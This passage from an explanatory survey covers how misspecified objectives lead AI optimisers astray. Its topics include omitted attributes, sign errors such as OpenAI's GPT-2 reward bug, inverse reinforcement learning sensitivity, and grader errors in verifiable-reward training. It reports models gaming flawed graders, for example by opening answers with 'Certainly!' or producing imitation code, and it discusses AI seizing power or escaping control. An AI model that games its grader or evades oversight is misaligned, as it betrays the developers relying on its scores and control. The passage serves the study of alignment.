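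"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates overoptimisation with a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, since these are easier to measure. As the system optimises this objective, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. It also ends below its starting point if the objective contains any other pair of attributes. If no score can fall below zero, the optimiser ends with about 7.1 for each counted attribute and 0 for the others, a total of about 14.1. The loss in this example is limited, unlike the loss in the paper's theorem, because large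 negative scores break the resource limit just as large positive ones do, so the total cannot fall below −20.

### Why the omission starts small and ends large

Neth illustrates the process with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where U = x + y. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither attribute is below zero. The best state has 3.32 of each, so U is 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the objective counts only happiness.

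Suppose the world starts with 3 of each. Let V = x + 3, as if beauty always stayed at 3. Adding the constant puts the objective on the same scale as U without changing what the optimiser chooses. The error E is then 3 − y. The table shows an optimiser that first uses up the spare resources and then starts to take resources from beauty.

| Happiness x | Beauty y | V | U | E | Beauty lost per further unit of happiness |
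|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 6.58 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 7.20 | 4.90 | 2.30 | 11 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 7.25 | 4.25 | 3.00 | 19 |

At the start, the omission does no harm because beauty isn't changing. A designer who tested V on past data, in which beauty had always been close to 3, would find it almost perfect. Wentworth describes this pattern, in which a proxy works well within some region but fails far outside it.

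The amount of beauty given up for each further unit of happiness then rises steeply, because each unit of happiness uses more resources than the last and each unit of beauty given up frees fewer. By the end, the optimiser is giving up 19 units of beauty for each unit of happiness. The ratio between the two sensitivities has also reached 19, so the same resources spent on beauty would add 19 times as much utility. V does not count the lost beauty, so the optimiser continues until none is left. The regret is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.40, after rounding.

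The loss occurs because the optimiser changes the omitted attribute. If it had to keep beauty at 3, it would stop at a U of 6.58, with a regret of only 0.06. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that an objective of this form agrees exactly with U as long as the omitted attributes don't change. They admit that it is difficult to keep a large and unknown set of attributes constant.

The theorem's unlimited loss appears when the floor on beauty is lower, so that ugliness can count as negative beauty. With a floor of −10 the optimiser ends with a U of −5.7, and with a floor of −100 it ends at −95.7. Happiness never exceeds 4.32, less than 0.08 above its final value in the table, but the optimiser will give up any amount of beauty for that gain because its objective includes only happiness.

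This result also depends on the objective staying fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps replacing the objective can do much better. Suppose each new objective covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity at that moment, and the optimiser holds all the others constant. Under some smoothness assumptions, the world then converges to the best feasible state. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, and that people use proxies because they can't do that.

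### Neth's objection and two other conditions

Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't imply that anyone ends up worse off. The theorem shows only that they would if some floor were low enough. In the example with happiness and beauty, compactness holds, but in a world that starts with 2 of each, the optimiser raises U from 4 to 4.25. The floor on beauty stops its decline before the loss cancels the gain in happiness.

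Compactness is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lowest possible value. If U can't fall below some number, then every state that the resource limit allows has at least that utility. These states include ones with attributes as far below zero as you like, so the set isn't bounded. Neth shows how implausible this restriction is by transforming U to take values between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. Optimisers of U and V choose the same states as before, and optimising V still leads to a worse outcome than optimising U. But compactness now fails, so the theorem no longer covers the case. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty, which is another reason not to require them.

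The rescaling also changes how large the damage looks. On the new scale the best state scores 0.999 and the optimiser's final state 0.986, so the mistake that reduced utility by over a third now reduces it by little more than 1%. Whether an omission is a disaster therefore depends on how much worse people consider the outcome, and the ranking of states doesn't contain that information.

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness.

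- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest U, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today.

The first theorem shows that the optimiser pushes all omitted attributes to their floors. If Minimal Balance also holds, the final state can't be the best one, so the regret is positive. If Actual Balance also holds, the final state is worse than the starting point. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, but Actual Balance holds only if U starts above 4.25. It therefore holds for a start at 3 of each but not at 2 of each.

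Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications and ignores their significance. The department may gain by publishing more papers that are each a little less significant. But if publishing only worthless papers, however many, would make the department worse than it is now, then Actual Balance holds and maximising the count eventually does harm.

These conditions are easier to accept than compactness, since Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance only on how states rank against today. But Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion it supports. It assumes that the world would be worse with the omitted attribute at its floor, which is where the optimiser will put it according to the first theorem. The argument therefore depends mostly on that theorem, which assumes that lowering any attribute always frees resources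 for the others. This is often false. A restaurant run only for profit still serves decent food, because diners who dislike it don't come back. In such cases the omitted attribute helps to produce the counted one, so the optimiser has a reason to preserve it, at least until it finds another way to increase the counted one.

The results also concern only the end of the process. As Neth acknowledges, they don't show how quickly things go wrong, and other forces may stop the optimiser from ever reaching the floor.

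### Disagreement about the size of the error

Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, questioned the fragility claim in 2022. She argued that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero, which is little evidence about smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But machine learning systems that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She expects systems trained on large amounts of human data to get values slightly wrong rather than to drop one entirely.

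The example with happiness and beauty supports her distinction. Suppose the objective is x + w·y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. The correct weight is w = 1, and w = 0 leaves beauty out.

| Weight on beauty, w | Regret with a floor of 0 | Regret with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 2.4 | Unlimited |

A weight that is 10% too low causes almost no loss, and even a weight of 0.01 keeps the loss finite when beauty has no lower limit. Only a weight of exactly zero makes the loss unlimited, so in this example the theorem about omitted attributes doesn't extend to attributes that the objective undervalues. The small losses depend on the smooth trade-off, though. If attributes trade off along a straight line, a slightly wrong weight can move the choice all the way to a corner.

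Her analogy with faces is less convincing for a learned objective than for a generator. A generator learns noses because every face in its photographs has one, whereas a reward model learns from differences between options. If the two options in every pair that people compared were about equally beautiful, people's choices contain no information about the weight of beauty, and a weight of zero fits the data as well as a weight of one. The values most at risk are therefore those that people have never had to make choices about, because ordinary life always supplied them. Boredom may be one of these, since nobody collecting ratings today would think to offer a choice between a varied life and a billion years of the same afternoon.

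Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the achievable value, but rejects the inference that a great future is very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed for designs that fly. Likewise, only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produce working wings, but flight still evolved. This is a good reason not to treat an AI system's values as a random draw from all possible values. But engineers could build another prototype after one crashed, and natural selection eliminated countless failures. Designers have less chance to learn from an omission that shows up only under strong optimisation, especially if the system can resist correction by then.

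### Disagreement about the pressure

The face generator also differs from an optimiser because it produces typical faces. A search for the image that scores highest on a face detector often ends with a strange pattern that no person would call a face. Both systems may have learned about faces equally well, but only the search selects for the detector's errors. Grace's example is therefore good evidence about systems that imitate people and weaker evidence about systems that maximise a learned score.

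Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, argues that whether value is fragile depends on what changes and how hard something then optimises the result. Changing one term in a formula that a powerful optimiser will maximise is different from slightly changing a person. For example, two siblings with slightly different values can each run the family business without either finding the other's decisions worthless.

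Even MIRI expects one kind of change to be harmless. Instead of giving an AI system a list of good things, designers might build it to work out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better. If two teams both succeeded at this, and one team's researchers were 20% kinder, MIRI hopes that the results would be about equally good. The outcome is still sensitive to the final set of values that the system optimises, but small differences in the designers' intentions may matter little if the method corrects for them.

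Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates two easily confused claims. The first is that people or machines with slightly different starting attitudes would end up with different values after careful reflection. The second is that slightly different values lead to very different futures when something optimises hard for them. Either could be true without the other. For instance, many starting points might lead to the same values, but any remaining difference might still be disastrous.

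He also thinks the fragility claim is convincing only when optimisation is fairly extreme. The standard example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips hides this, because even a modest effort to make paperclips creates nothing that people value. A more realistic system might try to be helpful, harmless and honest with slightly wrong ideas of all three. In ordinary situations it would behave much like a system with the right ideas, and it's unclear how hard it would have to optimise before it behaved differently.

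Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument for the hope that sharing power among many AI systems would reduce the pressure. If each system controls part of the universe and none minds repetition, the result is many repeated experiences instead of one. Competition might stop each system from pursuing its own goal to the limit, but the compromises they reach needn't contain anything people care about.

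In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that an AI system can be safe even if its motivations are quite alien, as long as it reliably refuses to seize power or escape human control in the situations it actually meets. Such a system doesn't need values that would produce a good future under extreme optimisation, because it won't impose them on the future. This lowers the standard considerably, but it makes safety depend on a different kind of accuracy, because the system must keep refusing even in unfamiliar situations where seizing power or escaping would serve its other goals very well.

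### Disagreement about the shape of human values

Even with the same omission and pressure, the loss depends on how values combine. One reply to Yudkowsky is that human values are more like a phone book, which is almost as good with one entry missing, than a phone number, which is useless with one digit missing.

The two pictures correspond to multiplying values together and adding them up. Suppose people have ten values and ten units of resources to divide among them, and the objective leaves out one value. The optimiser gives that value nothing and divides the resources equally among the other nine, so each gets about 1.11 units instead of 1.

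| How the ten values combine | U with the full objective | U with one value omitted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the square roots (phone book) | 10 | 9.49 | 95% |
| Product (phone number) | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Stronger optimisation can't increase the 5% loss in the first row, because the optimiser has already taken everything from the omitted value. In the second row, the other nine values can't make up for a zero, however many resources they receive.

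Human values probably include both kinds. Consciousness is a plausible multiplier, because discoveries and friendships may be worth nothing if nobody experiences anything. A sense of humour looks more like an entry in the phone book. This fits *Value is Fragile*, which claims only that some omissions would be fatal. The disagreement is then about how many values are multipliers, and neither the essay nor the phone-book reply gives a way to count them.

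The phone-book picture also assumes that the omitted value can't fall below zero. If the missing entry is freedom from suffering, an optimiser might create enormous suffering as a by-product. The total could then fall without limit even though the values add up, as in the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

Carlsmith allows for several exceptions to fragility. The first is satiable values, which a modest amount of resources satisfies almost completely. Someone who wants a long and happy life for everyone now alive needs only a tiny part of the universe, so an optimiser with different values could take the rest and that person would still get nearly everything they want. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would get only a tiny fraction of what they want in the same future.

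Values concerned only with avoiding harms are another exception. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would consider a lifeless universe full of paperclips as good as any other universe without suffering. But if designers leave this value out of the objective of a system that creates minds, the result may be the worst of all, because suffering has no obvious upper limit.

The third exception is an optimiser with some concern for what others value. Whether a little concern is enough depends on how the optimiser trades it off against its other goals. Suppose a system puts 99% of the weight on its own projects and 1% on people's interests. If it values both in proportion to the resources they receive, it gets more value from spending every unit on its own projects, so people get nothing. If each has diminishing returns, so that the system maximises 0.99 × log(own share) + 0.01 ×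 log(people's share), people get exactly 1% of everything. For people with satiable values, 1% of a galaxy's resources would be far more than they need.

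## Small slips in writing or inferring the function

One wrong character can ruin an objective that leaves nothing out, and another wrong character can do no harm at all. In the earlier example of a best speed, the utility of driving at s km/h was

U = 10 − 0.01(s − 50)².

Suppose the car can drive at any speed from 0 to 130 km/h. Each row below changes a single character of the formula.

| Objective V | Speed chosen | True utility U | Regret |
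|---|---|---|---|
| 90 − 0.01(s − 50)² | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 − 0.01(s − 51)² | 51 | 9.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 − 0.01(s − 80)² | 80 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 − 0.01(s + 50)² | 0 | −15 | 25 |
| 10 + 0.01(s − 50)² | 130 | −54 | 64 |

The function depends smoothly on the number 50, so changing it slightly does little harm, as with any flat maximum. *Formalizing the fragility of values* makes the same point about convex loss functions.

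A sign can't be slightly wrong. If we replace the −0.01 with a coefficient k, the car drives at 50 km/h for every negative k, is indifferent between all speeds when k is zero, and drives at 130 km/h for every positive k. The formula in the last row differs from the correct one by a single character, but its uniform error is 128, so the row still satisfies the 2e bound.

If V = −U, a more accurate U only makes the optimiser better at finding what people most want to avoid. But a full reversal is easy to notice because it ranks every pair of outcomes backwards, so comparing a smooth trip with a collision is enough to reveal it. A sign error is more dangerous if it enters after the check, or affects only a term that ordinary cases don't involve.

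### The sign bug at OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a sign error that entered through a change to working code. They were training OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on several tasks, one of which was to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People picked the best of four continuations, a reward model r learned from their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to maximise

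R = r − β log(π/ρ).

Here π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to a text. The second term is the usual KL penalty, which keeps the writing natural. When the code worked, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

A reorganisation of the code then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because flipping all of R turns the penalty into a bonus for unnatural writing. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two flips cancelled for that term, and the model in effect maximised

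−r − β log(π/ρ),

which favours fluent text that people dislike.

The labellers were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the faulty training run quickly taught the model to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The instructions were sound, but clearer ratings of the worst text gave the faulty run a clearer target.

The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. An automatic check that the score was rising wouldn't have helped, because the score rises during training whether the objective is correct or flipped. Reading a few outputs would have been enough to reveal the problem. Ziegler and colleagues suggest something like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers pull to stop the assembly line, so that any labeller could halt a training run that had gone wrong.

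### Near misses and wide misses

The bug did more damage because half of the objective still worked. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that getting an advanced AI's values almost right might likewise be worse than getting them completely wrong. His example comes from the 2016 US election. An aide asked the Clinton campaign's IT staff whether a security warning sent to the campaign's chairman was real. Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email", but later said that he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply let hackers in, whereas gibberish would have done no harm.

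Tomasik describes two near misses. In the first (SignFlip), an AI system has a perfect copy of humanity's utility function, but something reverses the sign and the system fills the universe with torment. In the second (MisconfiguredMinds), people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the system's definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe mental illness. A system designed only to make paperclips wouldn't have that reason to create minds. Tomasik expects much less suffering per mind in MisconfiguredMinds than in SignFlip, because the system isn't optimizing for suffering.

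A rough calculation shows how unlikely a sign flip must be for an AI system's concern about suffering to do more good than harm. Let S be the most suffering anyone could create, and suppose the future will contain a millionth of S by default. The concern can then prevent at most S/1,000,000, but if its sign flips, the system creates nearly S. On average, the concern does more harm than good if the chance of a flip is above one in a million.

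This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The millionth is only an illustration, and a default of 1% would raise the break-even chance to 1%. It also assumes that the system is powerful enough to approach the maximum, that nobody stops it in time, and that the badness of suffering grows in proportion to its amount. The argument also does not apply to every goal. Paperclips are already rare compared with how many there could be, so a system that minimised them could destroy very few.

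SignFlip is a near miss only in the text of the specification. MisconfiguredMinds is a near miss in the definition of a concept, but the system then creates enormous numbers of the minds it misjudges, so the error is large for the outcomes it produces. The 2e bound rules out both kinds of disaster if the uniform error is small.

Tomasik suggests that near-miss risk rises and then falls as people do more alignment research, since the risk is zero both when nobody aims at human values and when the attempt succeeds perfectly. The curve doesn't show which side of the peak the world is on, and it leaves out every other source of suffering. He isn't sure that near misses are worse overall, because a paperclip maximiser might simulate creatures in agony if this helped its work, whereas a system with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst torments. He also calls SignFlip a toy example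 that is "hopefully unrealistic".

Tomasik proposes ordinary engineering checks: error-correcting memory in case a cosmic ray flips a bit, sanity checks, and independent teams that each specify the utility function. If three teams each had an independent 1% chance of making a sign error, the chance that all three would make one is one in a million. But a bug like OpenAI's could still reverse the sign afterwards, in code that all three specifications share. Tomasik thinks research on avoiding near misses would do more good than increasing or decreasing ordinary alignment research.

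### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Instead of writing a reward function, designers can infer one from what people do. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it requires a model of how people act given what they want. The usual model is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, which assumes people are more likely to take better actions. People are also short-sighted, overestimate their control over events and make other systematic mistakes, so the model is always somewhat wrong.

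Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how wrong a model of human behavior can be before the reward inferred with it is badly wrong. Let θ* be the parameters of the true reward and θ̃ the parameters that make the observed actions most probable under the assumed human model. The error in the human model is the KL divergence between how the person really acts and how the model predicts they will act.

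Their instability theorem applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions. However small a number ε you choose, it claims, there is a possible human who differs from the model by less than ε in every state and for every reward, and for whom

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × (the largest squared distance between two parameter settings).

The factor of ½ is too high. If there is one parameter between 0 and 1, a learner that infers 0.5 is at most 0.5 away from the true value, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. The construction in the proof supports a factor of about ¼, which still means an error of half the full range.

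In the paper's example, actions are numbers from 0 to 1. A person with θ near 0 prefers low numbers, and a person with θ near 1 prefers high ones. The learner sees a single action, exactly 1, and infers that θ is near 1. The person's θ is actually near 0, but they are strangely drawn to a tiny region around 1, which makes actions there a billion times more likely than the model predicts. If the region is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, the person still chooses an action there less than once in a million tries, and the KL divergence is below 0.00001 nats.

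Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because it puts the quirk in the action that the learner observes. That action has the highest probability density, but the person almost never does anything like it. The construction needs continuous actions because the most likely of five possible actions, for example, must have a probability of at least 20%, and if the model had considered that action very unlikely, the KL divergence would be large.

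### A bound for better-behaved people

To exclude such quirks, Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity. For each action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, an action that loses appeal as a reward increases can't regain it as the reward increases further. They then prove that

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL,

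where KL is now an average over the states that the person actually visits, for the true reward. With unlimited data, a short proof is possible.

- The learner picks the θ̃ that gives the person's actions the highest average log-probability under the assumed model.
- Because this average curves downwards at a rate of at least c, it is lower at θ* by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
- The drop equals the model's KL divergence from the person's behaviour at θ* minus its divergence at θ̃. KL is never negative, so the drop is at most the divergence at θ*.

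The bound is linear in KL, but it limits the squared error. With c = 2, a KL of 0.01 allows a typical error of 0.1, and reducing that error to 0.01 would require a KL a hundred times smaller.

Even simple tasks can violate the log-concavity assumption. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk about this work, Dragan (2023) said that log-concavity is probably not true of human behaviour, "but almost".

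The guarantee can also be too loose to use. If the model assumes a discount factor of g and the person's is g′, Hong and colleagues limit the KL divergence to

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |g − g′| / ((1 − g)(1 − g′)).

With five actions, a largest reward of 3, g = 0.98 and g′ = 0.97, the limit is 500 nats, which guarantees almost nothing, so the evidence that small errors are harmless in practice comes mainly from the experiments.

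The first experiments used three grids of eight by four squares. Reaching the goal earned 3, stopping at a nearer waypoint earned 1, and falling into lava earned nothing. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner inferred the goal's reward from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4, while the simulated person either underestimated the chance of a stray move or was too short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward was small when the KL divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

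Hong and colleagues then used the video game Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the landing pad was in. In ten samples of 10,000 observations each, the pattern was the same for simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. They also trained a policy to imitate ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell without sudden jumps as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

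These results are encouraging but narrow. Each task had one unknown number, so there were few ways for the inference to go wrong. In the test with human data, the assumed model also moved straight towards the truth. A real attempt to improve a model of people may instead fix one bias and leave another that the first had been cancelling out.

Hong and colleagues measure parameter error rather than regret because people want to use an inferred reward in new environments, some of which greatly amplify small disagreements between two rewards. They conclude that no bound on performance is possible without knowing the new environment. That conclusion is too strong if the reward changes smoothly with its parameters, because a small parameter error then causes only a small uniform error in the reward, and the 2e bound limits the regret in every environment. But the bound may be too loose to rule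 out any outcome, as in the earlier example of the agent that stayed at the means.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring distance between parameters at all. If R is a tiny reward function, R and −R are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead start as Karwowski and colleagues did, by removing everything that can't affect the ranking. They then scale what is left to length 1 and take half the distance between the results. The measure is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones, and it limits the worst-case regret as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two rewards. (Skalse and Abate describe it as nearly a right angle,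 but by their formula a right angle gives 0.71.)

By this measure, inference can fail after an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 0.01. Under the Boltzmann model they choose A 50.25% of the time, and with the opposite preference they would choose it 49.75% of the time. A slight habit of picking whichever option comes first could therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate don't find this case very worrying by itself, since such weak preferences are unlikely. But they prove that the problem remains even if every reward function has the same overall size, because nearly all of that size can come from parts that don't affect behaviour. In the example, a wrong choice loses only 0.01 on the original scale, although that is the entire difference in value between A and B.

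Skalse and Abate also prove a more surprising theorem about discount factors. If the learner assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the person's true one, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true reward. Suppose a detour gives a reward of 990 at once and a penalty of 1,000 one step later. A person with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent to it, since 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so a learner who assumes 0.99 can't tell from behaviour whether the reward function includes this reward and penalty. But a person with a factor of 0.98 values the detour at 990 − 980 = 10 and would give up anything worth less than 10 to take it. However close the two factors are, a large enough reward and penalty can make this difference in value as big as you like.

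The same is true of mistakes about what actions do. In a variant of one of their examples, a move to the right on a slippery floor goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for all three results, and another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery floor, so a person there behaves the same way under either. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the first gives 1 for moving right and the second gives −1.

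These theorems are compatible with the milder result of Hong and colleagues, who limit the size of rewards and assume that only one reward fits the data best. If no reward could exceed 3, a mismatch of 0.01 could shift the value of a one-step loan by at most 0.03. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyze the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards defeats the guarantee even if most pairs cause no trouble. They suggest restricting the candidates to plausible rewards, as long as the true one is still among them. The danger of a slightly wrong human model therefore depends largely on what else the designers know about the reward.

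Some mistakes are always harmless. If the learner misjudges how random a Boltzmann-rational person is, the inferred reward is off by a constant factor, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. But even a correct model may not be enough. Psychologists have found that people discount the future hyperbolically rather than by a constant factor per step, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

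### Guarantees under narrower assumptions

Later papers get more positive results by making stronger assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a reward learned from a slightly mistaken expert transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own reward. It assumes that some reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, which rules out the problem cases above. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers settings where nobody sees the full state of the world. With suitable tuning, the bias from a wrong model of what is hidden shrinks roughly with the square root of the model's error, so reducing the bias tenfold requires reducing the model's error about a hundredfold.

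*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still working out how to get what they want. If we assume only that their average regret eventually vanishes, their choices may reveal too little about the options they reject for us to infer their reward. If they are Boltzmann-rational throughout, the paper can bound the largest error in the inferred reward (the uniform error), depending on how often they visit each state. But the paper acknowledges that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would need perfect estimates of each action's value, which real learners don't have.

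The reward models behind chatbots depend on a human model too. They use the Bradley–Terry comparison formula given earlier, in which the odds of preferring one option to another multiply along a chain. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that when preferences are nearly certain, a small change in one can greatly change the model's prediction of another. For example, if people prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C 1% of the time, the odds of A over C are 99 × 1/99 = 1, or a probability of 50%. If the first figure is really 99.9%, the odds become 999/99, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C 91% of the time. The prediction has moved by 41 percentage points because one preference changed by less than one point. If both starting preferences were 50%, the same change would move the prediction by less than one point.

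Better models of people should help, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tries to counter bias by adjusting the assumed level of rationality to the responses people are judging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who proved that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to learn people's biases and their rewards together from the same behaviour. Someone who always chooses the best option under a reward function R behaves exactly like someone who always chooses the worst option under −R. Behaviour alone can't determine even the sign of the reward, so the learner has to start with some assumption about how people choose.

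## Random and systematic errors in the measured utility

Designers can infer what people want from behaviour, or they can have a grader score each result and use the score as a measured utility. Such scores can be wrong even if nobody disputes what a good result is. For example, a grader may reject "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2".

Language models now learn much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a grader gives each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The grader may compare the answer with a key, run a program against tests, or use another language model to judge it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of graders' errors in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

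Take a grader that wrongly fails 20% of good answers and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones, whatever the answer. If r is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the expected score is

0.1 + 0.7r.

The average measured score is a positive affine transformation of true accuracy, so it ranks policies correctly. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.52, and one that is right half the time averages 0.45. A single score can still be off by a full point, so an optimiser that picks one answer based on one score is exposed to the optimizer's curse. Over many answers, the random errors average out.

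### What random errors cost

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what such errors do to a common training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average removes the 0.1, which all answers share. What remains is the factor

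J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate),

where a false positive is a bad answer that passes and a false negative is a good answer that fails. In the example, J is 0.7.

In Rad and colleagues' simplified model of training, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and grows if J is negative. So as long as J is positive, random errors change the speed of learning but not the result. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps.

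Their equation implies that grader errors slow training more near the end, because a grader that fails some good answers keeps penalising a model that is nearly always right. With the grader in the example, going from 50% to 90% correct takes about 1.7 times as many steps as with a perfect grader, and going from 50% to 99% takes about 3.3 times as many.

Experiments broadly support the theory. As Gupta and Joshi recount, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the reward on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. When half the rewards were reversed, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was 0.4, so the theory is incomplete.

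It also assumes unlimited training. Rad and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-3B only two passes over the data when training it to write Python programs. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model solved 20.8% of problems after training with correct rewards. With a J of 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, can make part of the loss permanent. With a penalty of weight β, and ignoring GRPO's rescaling of scores within each group, the best penalised policy multiplies the starting odds of a good answer by e^(J/β). If β = 0.25 and the model starts at 50% good answers, that policy gives 98% with a perfect grader, 94% with a J of 0.7, and 69% with a J of 0.2, however long training lasts. This helps explain why El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a KL penalty and a fixed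 amount of training, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors. They had also switched off clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the model. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

Developers who know the error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a correction that makes the reward right on average. In the example, developers would subtract 0.1 from each score and divide the result by 0.7, so a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. Good answers then average 1 and bad ones 0.

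### Bad answers that pass more often than good ones

All of this assumes that the grader treats every bad answer alike. Suppose instead that one kind of bad answer passes 90% of the time. If this kind makes up 1% of bad answers, and the rest pass about 9.2% of the time, the overall false positive rate is still 10% and J is still 0.7. But a model that writes only this kind of answer averages 0.9, which is higher than the 0.8 average of a model that is always right, so an optimiser that finds these answers ends up producing no good ones.

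An optimiser that reaches the maximum will therefore choose a good answer if the grader passes some kind of good answer more often than every kind of bad one. This holds even if the grader rejects most other good answers, so its average error rates matter less than this comparison.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effects of random and systematic errors by adding them to a perfect grader. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on other features of the question or answer. They trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with the perfect grader.

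| Grader's error | Effect on true accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at rates of 20% or 50% | Mostly just a delay | Correct sums |
| Fails every answer in English | A longer delay | Correct sums, in Chinese (Qwen) |
| Passes answers that are close enough | Stalls below the normal level | Approximate sums |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% | Mostly correct sums that open with "Certainly!" |
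| Passes anything containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% | Imitation code with a made-up result |

The two percentages come from Gupta and Joshi, who report 85.6% for the same training with a perfect grader. They also note that OLMo ended lower when the grader randomly marked half of all good answers wrong.

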